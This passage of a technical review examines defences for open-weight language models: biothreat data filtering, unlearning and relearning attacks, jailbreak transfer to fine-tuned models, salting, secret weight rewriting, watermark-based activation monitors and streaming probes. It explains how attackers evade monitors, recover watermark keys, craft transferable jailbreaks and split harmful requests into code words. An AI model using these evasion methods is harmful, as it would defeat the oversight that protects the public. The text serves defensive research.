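### Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

Because removal is this hard, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents related to biological threats and some without. To filter the documents, they had a language model list suspicious terms from 24,453 papers and other documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to drop it. Over 90% of documents did not need the classifier,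 so filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list caught, about 8% of the pretraining text and 9% of the text for the final training phase. This removed a lot of harmless biology, but the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards the study tested.

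In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) add active suppression to filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of a training corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent badly damages a finished model, but here the ordinary training between ascent steps can repair general abilities.

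The relearning test measured how many tokens of fine-tuning on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, each model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on the full corpus. In the table, token filtering means removing medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. The researchers applied RMU to the model trained on filtered documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
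|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13M | 0.16M | 0.17M | 0.39M |
| 224 million | 0.12M | 0.18M | 0.17M | 0.47M |
| 521 million | 0.12M | 0.18M | 0.16M | 1.58M |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10M | 0.23M | 0.15M | 2.09M |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed over 20 times as many tokens as the one with filtering alone, and the ratio grew with every increase in size. General performance suffered little. The results at 521 million parameters also show that a model's performance before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of its resistance. RMU raised the model's loss on medical questions slightly more than DETER did, but undoing RMU took only a tenth as many tokens.

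The protection is small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method they tested failed within their attack budget. They trained each model only once, and none had more than about a billion parameters, so the trend may not hold at the sizes operators use.

Their result for filtering alone was 100,000 tokens, against 300 million for O'Brien and colleagues. Much of this gap is probably due to the different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, whereas answering the WMDP questions requires particular facts. The models and the filtered subjects also differ, so neither figure shows how strong filtering is in general.

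An operator can benefit from data filtering only by choosing a model whose developer did it, which is currently difficult. O'Brien and colleagues released their models for research and didn't train them to compete with others of their size or to act as chatbots. Casper and colleagues note that developers of mainstream models often don't report how much data they filtered, and that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude from existing studies that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but doesn't give lasting protection for narrow scientific topics or against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. It is not yet known whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security work.

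### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

The usual explanation for filtering's success is that an attacker can quickly revive hidden knowledge but must teach absent knowledge from scratch. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) challenges the idea that absence alone guarantees slow recovery.

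They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when two random quantities are independent and grows the more one reveals about the other. For filtering, the two quantities are the excluded data and the trained weights. For unlearning, they are the right answer to a question and the model's internal representation of that question. A guarantee would be a rule that if the mutual information is zero, an attacker needs at least a certain number of fine-tuning steps.

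A very small model is enough to rule out any useful version of that rule. The input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the right answer is $Y = X$, and the model computes $Z = aX$ with a single weight $a$. The developer releases it with $a = 0$, so it always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The squared loss and its gradient are

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2, \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{da} = a - 1$$

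At $a = 0$ the gradient is $-1$, so one step of size 1 moves the weight to $a = 1$ and the model answers perfectly. The model lacked the knowledge before this step, but it was already set up so that a single step could add it. Large models may resemble this example to some degree, because general biology that passes the filter can make the hazardous part easier to learn.

The other half of the argument concerns the way a model's weights are scaled. Attention compares a query vector $q$ with a key vector $k$ by their dot product, and

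$$(s\,q)\cdot\big(k/s\big) = q\cdot k$$

for any positive $s$. Anyone with the weights can multiply those that produce queries by $s$ and divide those that produce keys by $s$, and the model will give exactly the same outputs. Fine-tuning changes, however. With plain gradient descent, the effective step becomes $s^2$ times smaller for the query weights and $s^2$ times larger for the key weights. The information in the model is the same at every $s$, so a guarantee based on information has to hold at whichever scale lets the attacker work fastest.

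Rosati and colleagues tried this on the published *Deep Ignorance* models. They fine-tuned the strictly filtered and the unfiltered model on some of the biology questions for 293 steps, with and without rescaling, and tested them on the rest. The figures are averages over three runs, except the number of steps, which is a median.

| Model | Scale $s$ | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, other questions |
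|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. It also made the unfiltered model look resistant, although its developers had removed nothing. Rosati and colleagues therefore conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is an artefact of scaling.

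That goes further than the experiment supports. On questions outside the training set, which test knowledge better, the rescaled filtered model still finished 6 points below the unfiltered one, though the difference is uncertain with only three runs. The experiment also rescaled only the filtered model to speed up its training, while a fair comparison would give each model its fastest scale. Training for 293 steps on exam questions with plain gradient descent is also a different attack from training for 10,000 steps on biological text. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget.

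The mathematical result from Rosati and colleagues is sound, but it covers only guarantees based on mutual information. It also measures an attacker's effort only in training steps, and assumes the attacker can rescale the model without adding to that count. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack in practice. A developer claiming tamper resistance has to measure it, and should let testers rescale the weights first. In a test on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, rescaling cut the number of steps needed to recover an unlearned task from 280 to 25.

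### What remains for an operator

Users who can only send prompts cannot run any of these relearning attacks. Shankar and colleagues argue that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, meaning a model equivalent to one retrained without the material, and find that no method they reviewed achieves it. Their standard accounts for attackers who have the weights. Against ordinary users of a self-hosted service, it would be enough to prevent prompts from retrieving the knowledge.

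Weak tamper resistance still matters if someone steals the served weights, because the thief can recover the removed knowledge with the same fine-tuning that the relearning test uses. A more common danger is that the operator's own fine-tuning undoes the unlearning. Jin and colleagues restored most of what RMU had suppressed by fine-tuning on data that contained no life science. An operator should therefore run the unlearning after its last round of fine-tuning and measure WMDP again whenever the weights change. Customers who can fine-tune their own versions of the model can also restore the removed knowledge.

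Prompts alone can recover suppressed knowledge after some unlearning methods but not others. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families, rewording or adding to the biology questions in fixed ways. One method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), had lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 66.5% to about 30%, but a simple change to the prompt raised it to 57.3%. With the same change, probes on the activations also found the right answers again, so the knowledge had been in the model all along.

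No comparable recovery occurred with the other seven methods. Three, including RMU and circuit breaking, also kept general ability close to that of the original models. Models treated with the remaining four, including TAR and gradient difference, scored lower on general questions, so they may have resisted recovery partly because they had become worse overall.

RMU's low score of about 31% depends partly on how badly formatted answers were scored. Only 40% of its answers were in the required format, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues counted every other answer as a guess worth 25%. However, reading the model's preferred option from its output probabilities gave similar results, and probes found no useful trace of the answers in its activations. RMU therefore resisted these prompts well, although it failed the fine-tuning tests on much larger models. The prompt results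 are more relevant to an operator worried mainly about users, but Jang and colleagues used static attacks and did not search for prompts designed to defeat RMU, as an adaptive attacker would.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information well when it appeared in the prompt, for instance after a search tool had retrieved it. Even complete unlearning would not prevent this, because unlearning is meant to preserve the model's ability to read and reason. This matters most for services that let the model search the web or read uploaded documents. Circuit breaking gave some protection in the same study, but the operator also has to control which sources the model can reach, or check the retrieved text before the model uses it.

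## Attackers who have the same public weights: transfer experiments

An attacker can develop jailbreaks on the public version of a model without leaving any trace in the operator's logs, then send the service only the prompts that worked. This is a security risk of building on an open-weight model, and it is greater when more of those prompts still work after the operator changes the weights.

### How many jailbreaks survive fine-tuning

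Tan and colleagues measured this on eight public chat models, seven with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. They fine-tuned each model separately on five datasets of general instructions, programming or school mathematics, which gave 40 fine-tuned models. Then they developed jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests on each public parent and tried them unchanged on the fine-tuned versions. A prompt counted only if it worked on both models:

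$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ works on the parent}\,]\cdot \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ works on the fine-tuned model}\,]$$

With GCG, the gradient-based suffix search, the transfer rate was between 9% and 40%, depending on the parent. Many of the prompts that did not transfer had already failed on the parent. Of the jailbreaks that worked on the parent, about 36–56% still worked after fine-tuning (the transfer rate divided by GCG's success rate on the parent).

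The researchers then designed an attack to find jailbreaks that survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned their own copies of the public model, recorded which jailbreaks still worked on the copies, and trained linear probes to predict this from the public model's activations. On Llama-2-7B, probes from the middle layers onwards were right about 75% of the time or more, even when the target was a mathematics model and none of the attacker's copies had been trained on mathematics. The resulting attack, which favours prompts with a high predicted chance of survival, reached average transfer rates of 63–89%.

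An operator could easily overlook this weakness, because the fine-tuned models refused nearly all harmful requests sent without a jailbreak, just as their parent models did. Compressing the weights to lower precision hardly changed the transfer rate. Further training on human preferences lowered it by 5 to 13 percentage points.

Hiding the name of the parent model offers limited protection. Jailbreaks developed on the wrong parent often still worked more than 60% of the time, although those developed on the right parent usually worked better. Tan and colleagues also cite work that identified a service's parent model with over 90% accuracy just by querying the service.

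The researchers used fairly light fine-tuning, with one pass through the data and a small learning rate, but report that varying both made little difference on Llama-2-7B. On two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the attack transferred 52–64% of the time. They fine-tuned those two with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions, so the result may not hold for full fine-tuning at that size.

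### Why similar models share weaknesses

Jailbreaks transfer from a model to its fine-tuned versions partly because the fine-tuned versions represent text in a similar way. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this link between representation and transfer on models that mostly weren't fine-tuned from the same model, in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, an earlier version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*.

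To compare two models, the researchers ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both. For each prompt they listed the 100 others with the closest activations, then measured how far the two models' lists agreed:

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

$G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models. The measure is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no pairs, and it works even when the models' activation vectors have different lengths. The prompts are harmless, so two models can't score as similar merely because they refuse the same things.

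The researchers tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model and measured each prompt's strength as the average harmfulness of ten replies. A jailbreak's strength on one model always predicted its success on a very similar model reasonably well, and the relationship was closest among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, so a low similarity score gives an operator little assurance that jailbreaks won't transfer.

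This is only a correlation, so Angell and colleagues tried to increase similarity deliberately. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the imitator's own refusals so that it would not lose its safety training. For Qwen-2.5 14B imitating Gemma-2 27B, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it imitated.

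The target had not changed, so with the fixed list of jailbreaks, success on the imitator had only become a better predictor of success on the target. But new jailbreaks developed on the imitator also transferred better than those developed on the original model.

An attacker could therefore learn something useful from an operator's service by asking only harmless questions, which a monitor for harmful requests would not flag. The gain may be small for someone who already has the parent model, because imitation had almost no effect on similarity when both models came from the same family.

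### Salting

When many organisations serve the same few models with little customisation, an attacker can prepare one list of jailbreaks and use it against all of them. Password thieves have similarly computed the scrambled forms of common passwords in advance, then looked up stolen entries in that list. Adding a random value, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it makes such a list useless. *Locking it down* (Vörös, 2025), an article from the security company Sophos, applies the idea of salting to language models.

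The method starts by computing the public model's refusal direction $r^*$ by subtracting averages, as Arditi and colleagues did. It then fine-tunes the model with an extra term in the loss. Written as a formula, Vörös's description amounts to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \sum_{l=16}^{20}\ \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} \cos\big(h_\theta^{(l)}(t),\ r^*\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the desired answers, which include refusals. The second is high when the activations on harmful prompts point along the old refusal direction, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The model therefore has to keep refusing while representing the refusal differently. Layers 16 to 20 are those where the activations lined up best with the old direction.

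Vörös tested salting on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, using 300 GCG jailbreaks for each that had all worked on the original model. After salting, 2.75% still worked on Llama-2-7B and 1.35% on Vicuna-7B. MMLU scores did not change noticeably, but MMLU does not measure over-refusal.

The starting point of 100% makes the improvement from salting look larger than it is, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, or a changed system prompt, already reduced attack success on Llama-2-7B to roughly 40–60%. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of the same model resisted almost half of the GCG jailbreaks that had worked on the parent. Since GCG suffixes are fragile, the effect of salting should be measured against ordinary fine-tuning rather than the unmodified model, and it is still large by that measure.

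However, the evidence covers only one type of attack and two old models of 7 billion parameters, and the study included no attacks designed against the salted versions. Vörös leaves larger models and other attacks, such as AutoDAN and TAP, to future work. He suggests that salting nearly reverses the refusal direction, so that a suffix built to suppress refusal in the public model encourages refusal in the salted one. If so, an attacker who worked on the salted model could target the new direction.

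The comparison with passwords also fails because the loss that Vörös describes, unlike a password salt, contains no random value. An attacker who knows the method could salt a public copy in the same way and prepare jailbreaks on it. An operator might avoid this by turning the activations towards a secret random direction, though this would need separate testing. In either case, a probe trained before salting may stop working, because salting changes the activations it reads.

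### Rearranging the weights in secret

Tan and colleagues propose a defence that does have a random secret. Before fine-tuning, the operator uses a secret key to rewrite the public weights without changing any of the model's answers. The operator then fine-tunes the rewritten model as usual.

Part of the rewriting shuffles the hidden units in each MLP, the small network that processes every token separately. Let $\phi$ be the function the MLP applies to each hidden unit:

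$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

A permutation matrix $P$ puts the units in a new order. The operator replaces $W_1$ with $PW_1$, $b_1$ with $Pb_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^{\top}$, which gives

$$W_2P^{\top}\phi\big(P(W_1x+b_1)\big)+b_2 = W_2P^{\top}P\,\phi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2 = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

The first step works because $\phi$ acts on each unit separately, so shuffling the units before or after applying $\phi$ gives the same result. The second works because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$. For example, swapping two units means swapping two rows of $W_1$ and the matching two columns of $W_2$, which leaves the sum unchanged.

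The other part rescales attention. The operator multiplies queries by random factors, divides keys by the same factors, and treats the remaining attention weights similarly. Rosati and colleagues used the same kind of rescaling to change how fast a model relearns.

The table gives average transfer rates over the five fine-tuned versions of each parent. The last three columns are for the researchers' own attack.

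| Public parent | GCG, no defence | No defence | Circuit breaking | Secret rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.4% | 69.6% | 54.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 75.8% | 61.6% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 89.0% | 66.8% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 24.4% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 23.4% |

Secret rewriting reduced transfer far more than circuit breaking did, and the researchers saw no noticeable loss in performance on the tasks they fine-tuned for. They also simulated an attacker who guesses a random key, applies it to the public model and fine-tunes the result. Each guess took about 12 GPU hours, and the best of ten gave an average transfer rate of 29.9% across three models, about the same as attacking without a guess.

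It is hard to explain why the defence works this well. Until fine-tuning starts, the rewritten model gives the same answers as the public one to every prompt, including every jailbreak. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves for a simple case that when two networks compute the same outputs through different representations, attacks on the input transfer between them but attacks on the representations don't. Users of a service attack the input, so an operator that rewrites the weights and serves the model without fine-tuning it gains no protection against them.

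Shuffling or rescaling can protect the model only by changing how fine-tuning proceeds. Shuffling is unlikely to do this, because standard training methods treat all hidden units alike. Fine-tuning a shuffled model should give a shuffled version of the model the operator would have had anyway. Rescaling can change fine-tuning by making updates to some weights have a larger effect and updates to others a smaller one.

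The output of every MLP and attention block is the same in the rewritten model, so the activations passed from layer to layer are too. This counts against Tan and colleagues' alternative explanation, that the rewritten model represents text differently. The large drop is even more surprising because they found that the learning rate had little effect on transfer. An operator should repeat the measurement on its own fine-tuned model before relying on this defence.

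### A monitor with a secret key

Someone with the public weights can also prepare against an activation monitor by training a similar probe on the public model and looking for jailbreaks that the probe misses. In *Robust Safety Monitoring of Language Models via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) try to make this harder by fine-tuning the model so that its activations point in a secret, random direction whenever it writes something harmful. The monitor looks for that direction.

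The key is a number that generates a random vector $w$. With $h_t$ for the activation at token $t$ of a reply, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} \big[\,\mathrm{KL}_t \mp \lambda\, a_t \cos(h_t, w)\,\big]$$

with a minus sign for harmful replies and a plus sign for harmless ones. Training therefore turns activations towards $w$ on harmful text and away from it on harmless text. The term $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is a Kullback–Leibler penalty that keeps the model's answers much the same. In a harmful reply, the weight $a_t$ rises from 0 where the harmful content begins to 1 at the end.

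In deployment, the monitor averages the cosine similarity between the activations and $w$ over the reply, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold that the operator sets using harmless replies. The monitor is meant to detect harmful replies rather than harmful requests, so a jailbreak that the model refuses should not set it off.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with four families of jailbreak. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that each monitor missed when it flagged 1% of harmless exchanges. LlamaGuard and QwenGuard are separate language models that classify text, and the probe is an ordinary activation probe.

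| Jailbreaks | LlamaGuard | QwenGuard | Probe | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings and role-play ("Jailbroken") | 64.3% | 61.2% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 85.1% | 76.6% | 86.4% | 67.0% |
| Other languages | 65.9% | 39.0% | 62.1% | 34.2% |
| Searched prompts (AutoDAN) | 89.9% | 87.5% | 75.3% | 67.9% |

The watermark did best on three of the four, but still missed between a third and two thirds of the harmful answers. The probe was clearly better on encodings and role-play, and it required no change to the model. QwenGuard and the probe also missed less on BeaverTails, a public set of labelled exchanges without these jailbreaks. A separate calibration in the same paper implies miss rates of 79% on nested fiction and 26% on other languages, so the table's figures could be off by around ten percentage points.

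The advertised gain of "up to 52%" appears to be the difference in AUROC between the watermark and LlamaGuard on jailbreaks in other languages. At a 1% false positive rate, the gap on the same jailbreaks is 32 points.

These attacks may also be less adaptive than Aremu and colleagues suggest, because the researchers describe selecting prompts for this comparison that produced harmful answers, without requiring that the prompts also escape each monitor. A separate experiment better represents an attacker who knows the method but not the key. The researchers collected jailbreaks that escaped detection under one key and tried them on models with other keys. The jailbreaks escaped detection less often on those models, but some still did. Some harmful answers, which an attacker would look for, produced only a weak signal whatever the key.

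Between 0.2% and 13.2% of attacks developed on a different model, Mistral-7B, succeeded against the watermarked Qwen without detection. An operator should not expect rates that low, because attackers can practise on the public version of its model.

The watermark worked much better for guarding specific facts. The researchers taught a model invented secrets about 20 fictional entities and gave each one its own vector. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the monitor caught about 80% of requests for a secret. In the earlier example of a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, this would mean 80 real alarms and about 100 false ones, a precision of 44%. The test suits an operator that wants to know when its model reveals particular confidential records, but harmful content in general is far more varied.

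Watermarking also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.2% to 77.1%, while scores on four of the six tests changed by less than two points. Other language models labelled which content was harmful, so the watermark may miss the same harmful content that they do.

### How long a secret lasts

Someone who steals the served weights doesn't need the key, because they can develop jailbreaks directly on the stolen copy. They could probably also work out what the operator changed. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with the rewritten weights could approximate their key. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that when weights are rescaled to hinder fine-tuning, an attacker can detect the imbalance between layers and correct it.

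A watermark is unlikely to stay hidden either. The thief could average the activations on harmful text and on harmless text, then subtract one average from the other, the same method researchers use to find the refusal direction. Watermark training increases this difference, so the result should be close to the secret vector. Aremu and colleagues exclude attackers who can read activations, and they have no proof that stronger attacks by people without that access would fail.

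An attacker who obtains only the watermark key can train a copy of the public model with that key and search for harmful prompts that escape the copy's monitor. The copy would not match the served model exactly, but in the experiment with different keys, evasion was highest when the attacker had practised with the correct key.

Most attackers will have only an account, without the key or the weights. The tests of salting and secret rewriting used jailbreaks prepared in advance, so they don't show what happens when an attacker rewords a prompt after each refusal. Such an attacker can find a prompt that works without discovering the secret change. Secrecy helps by forcing attackers to do more of this trial and error on the operator's own service, where the operator can log it, limit attempts and close accounts.

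The operator's response to alarms can also give the attacker information. In the watermarking study, the attacker never learns whether an alarm went off. If the operator blocks every flagged reply, the attacker learns which prompts the monitor detects and can keep changing them until one gets through. Reviewing alarms later reveals less, but the harmful reply still reaches the attacker. For the most dangerous subjects, blocking is probably better, even though it reveals more about the monitor.

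An operator can replace a leaked key because neither method depends on a particular key. For a watermark, the operator generates a new vector, fine-tunes the model again from unwatermarked weights and sets a new threshold. For secret rewriting, it has to repeat the fine-tuning from the public weights. Rewriting the finished model would leave its answers the same, so old jailbreaks would still work. Tan and colleagues needed about 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters, so replacing a key is affordable at that size. A new key won't stop jailbreaks that escape detection under every key, and the operator would have to find those by attacking its own service.

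## Running costs and evidence from deployed monitors

An activation monitor has to score every exchange, harmless or not, so the operator needs to know how much it slows the model and how often it interferes with real users.

### The cost of a probe in operations

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. If it reads all $L$ layers of a model whose activation vectors have width $d$, it performs about $2Ld$ operations per token. A separate classifier, usually a smaller language model, performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token for each of its $N$ parameters, or about $2N$ operations per token.

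Take gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers and a width of 2,880, and a classifier with 4 billion parameters:

$$2Ld = 2\times 36\times 2{,}880 = 207{,}360, \qquad 2N = 2\times 4\times 10^9 = 8\times 10^9$$

The classifier needs nearly 39,000 times as many operations as the probe. It also takes up about 8 GB of GPU memory at 16 bits per parameter, while the probe has about 104,000 weights. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison for Google's Gemma models in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and conclude that a probe adds effectively no computation per token.

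### Getting activations out of an inference engine

This arithmetic applies only once the probe has the activations. Operators normally serve a model through an inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM, which handles many users' requests at once. To save time, the engine can record its sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replay it without waiting for instructions from the main processor. It also merges neighbouring operations, so some intermediate results never reach the GPU's main memory.

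Research code usually reads activations with a hook, a small Python function that runs between two layers. A hook interrupts the recorded sequence, so the engine falls back to a slower way of running the model. If the hook also copies the activations to ordinary memory before the next layer can start, the GPU sits idle during the copy.

In March 2026, IBM researchers released vLLM Hook, a plug-in that reads or changes a model's internal states inside vLLM. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the first version on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Even at one request per second, the first token took 152–252 milliseconds to arrive, compared with 12–34 milliseconds without the plug-in. The paper reports this as a slowdown of 10 to 15 times, and each later token took 5 to 8 times as long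 as normal.

The paper's own system, DMI-Lib, avoids both problems. It copies activations into a reserved part of GPU memory as one more step in the recorded sequence, and a separate process moves them to ordinary memory while the model continues running. This added less than 10% to the time per output token at up to 16 requests per second. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

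Both results come from runs that exported the activations of every layer, which few monitors need. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that is about 262 KB per token at 16 bits per number, or 2.6 GB for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. Exporting one layer would reduce this to 82 MB. Running the probe on the GPU and exporting only a four-byte score for each token would reduce it to 40 KB.

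Yu and colleagues confirm that overhead depends on the amount of data exported. As they varied the number of hooks, overhead ranged from 0.4% to 16.9% with DMI-Lib and from 27.6% to 300.2% with ordinary PyTorch hooks. In their most extreme test, in which the model only read prompts and 325 sets of internal values were exported, even DMI-Lib made the run several times slower. Reading a prompt produces activations faster than writing a reply because the model processes many prompt tokens at once.

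When activations arrive faster than the hardware can export them, DMI-Lib can either slow the model down or stop recording some requests. Skipping requests may be acceptable in research, but it would leave a safety monitor with gaps when the service is busiest, and an attacker could create that load deliberately. This is another reason to compute the score on the GPU.

The March figures for vLLM Hook are also out of date. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the current version keeps CUDA graphs by default and slows generation only slightly, but it gives no timings. It also advises operators to hook as few internal states as possible. Operators can measure the slowdown by timing their own engine with and without the probe, hooking only the layers the probe reads.

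### Separate guard models

An alternative to monitoring activations is to use a guard model, a separate language model that reads the text. *AERIC* (2026) compares the two approaches on Qwen3-8B, using 63 harmful prompts and replies of up to 64 tokens. Its activation monitor increased the average response time by 2.34%. Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a guard that checks each new token, increased it by 79.40%. ShieldGemma-9B and WildGuard, rerun after every eight tokens, increased it by 158.73% and 216.74%.

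The activation monitor combines three linear scores at each token $t$ and smooths the result:

$$g_t = f_t - \alpha c_t + \beta r_t, \qquad m_t = 0.3\,g_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}$$

The first score, $f_t$, estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. The second, $c_t$, is high for safe and supportive replies, so that a sympathetic answer about a painful subject doesn't set off an alarm. The third, $r_t$, measures how far the activations have moved from those of the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe replies. The software raises an alarm when the running average $m_t$ reaches a threshold, and it has to store only the average's previous value.

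The comparison somewhat overstates the overhead of guard models. The researchers ran it on one GPU with a standard research library instead of a fast inference engine. ShieldGemma and WildGuard normally judge a complete text once, so calling them after every eight tokens takes more computation than normal use. An operator could also run a guard on a second GPU, which would take less time but require more hardware.

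Text-based guards can also be fast if they are well engineered. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a guard into vLLM that never reads the served model's activations. It converts the text into vectors with three small embedding models and flags text that differs too much from a collection of safe examples. By running these checks alongside the model on the same GPU, they kept the overhead below 6% on a workload of 5,000 prompts, even when checking every 20 tokens. An operator should therefore choose between probes and small text guards mainly by how well they detect misuse.

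The detection results in *AERIC* are less impressive than its speed. The monitor raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of HarmBench requests to Qwen3-8B, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B. However, the researchers set the monitor's threshold to allow alarms on up to 10% of safe examples, which could mean about 100,000 false alarms in a million harmless exchanges, and left the guards at their default settings. Most of the monitor's alarms came within the first eight tokens, so it may often have been reacting to the request rather than the reply. A guard that judges replies should raise no alarm when the model refuses, but this measure would count that as a missed detection.

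### Anthropic's streaming probe

Anthropic has published a much fuller account of a monitor running on real traffic to its closed Claude models. The monitor checks conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its predecessor used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply, and attackers exploited the split. Some scattered a harmful question through computer code and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model use harmless code words for dangerous chemicals, so the reply looked innocent without the prompt.

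Such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They took the difference as a sign that attackers could find tricks that reduce the model's ability even less.

Anthropic's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. A probe has this advantage automatically, because the activations at each token of the reply already carry information about the prompt. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe on the activations of all layers, joined into one long vector $\psi_t$ for each token. It produces a raw score $s_t$, and training averages the scores of the last 16 tokens:

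$$s_t = w\cdot\psi_t + b, \qquad \bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} s_{t-k}$$

Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd token from causing an alarm. If one token scores +20 and the 15 before it score −4 each, the average is −2.5, which is below zero and so still counts as harmless. When the model is running, a moving average like the one in *AERIC* replaces the 16-token window because it stores only one number.

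Training is harder for a streaming probe than for one that judges a finished exchange. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Suppose a conversation begins with 100 harmless tokens and ends with 20 harmful ones. The label says "harmful", so an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for correctly treating the first 100 tokens as harmless. Anthropic's loss weights each token by its own score:

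$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \omega_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{s}_t)\big), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{s}_t)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar{s}_{t'})}$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss for one token and $y$ is the exchange's label. If the harmless tokens score −4 and the harmful ones +4, the first 100 tokens receive about 0.2% of the weight, compared with 83% if all tokens counted equally. The probe's score can therefore stay low until the harmful part. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the highest scores, so a confident false alarm greatly increases the loss. This suits a streaming monitor, where one alarm is enough to cut off the rest of the reply.

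The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak earlier systems, none of which were in the training data. It did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and better than one about a third of that size. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and combining them helped most. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through. The probe's main disadvantage was flagging more harmless scientific questions.

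In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku-based classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Averaging helps partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. It also makes a very confident probe harder for the classifier to override than in a cascade where the second stage alone determines the result.

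### A month of traffic and 1,736 hours of attacks

Anthropic ran the system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, scoring real requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

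Nobody knows how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, but the false positive rate can hardly be above 0.05%, because the flags include real alarms as well as false ones. The best probes in the Gemini study had a false positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary short prompts. The two figures come from different traffic and subjects, and weapons questions are rarer than computer security questions. The shadow deployment gives no miss rate.

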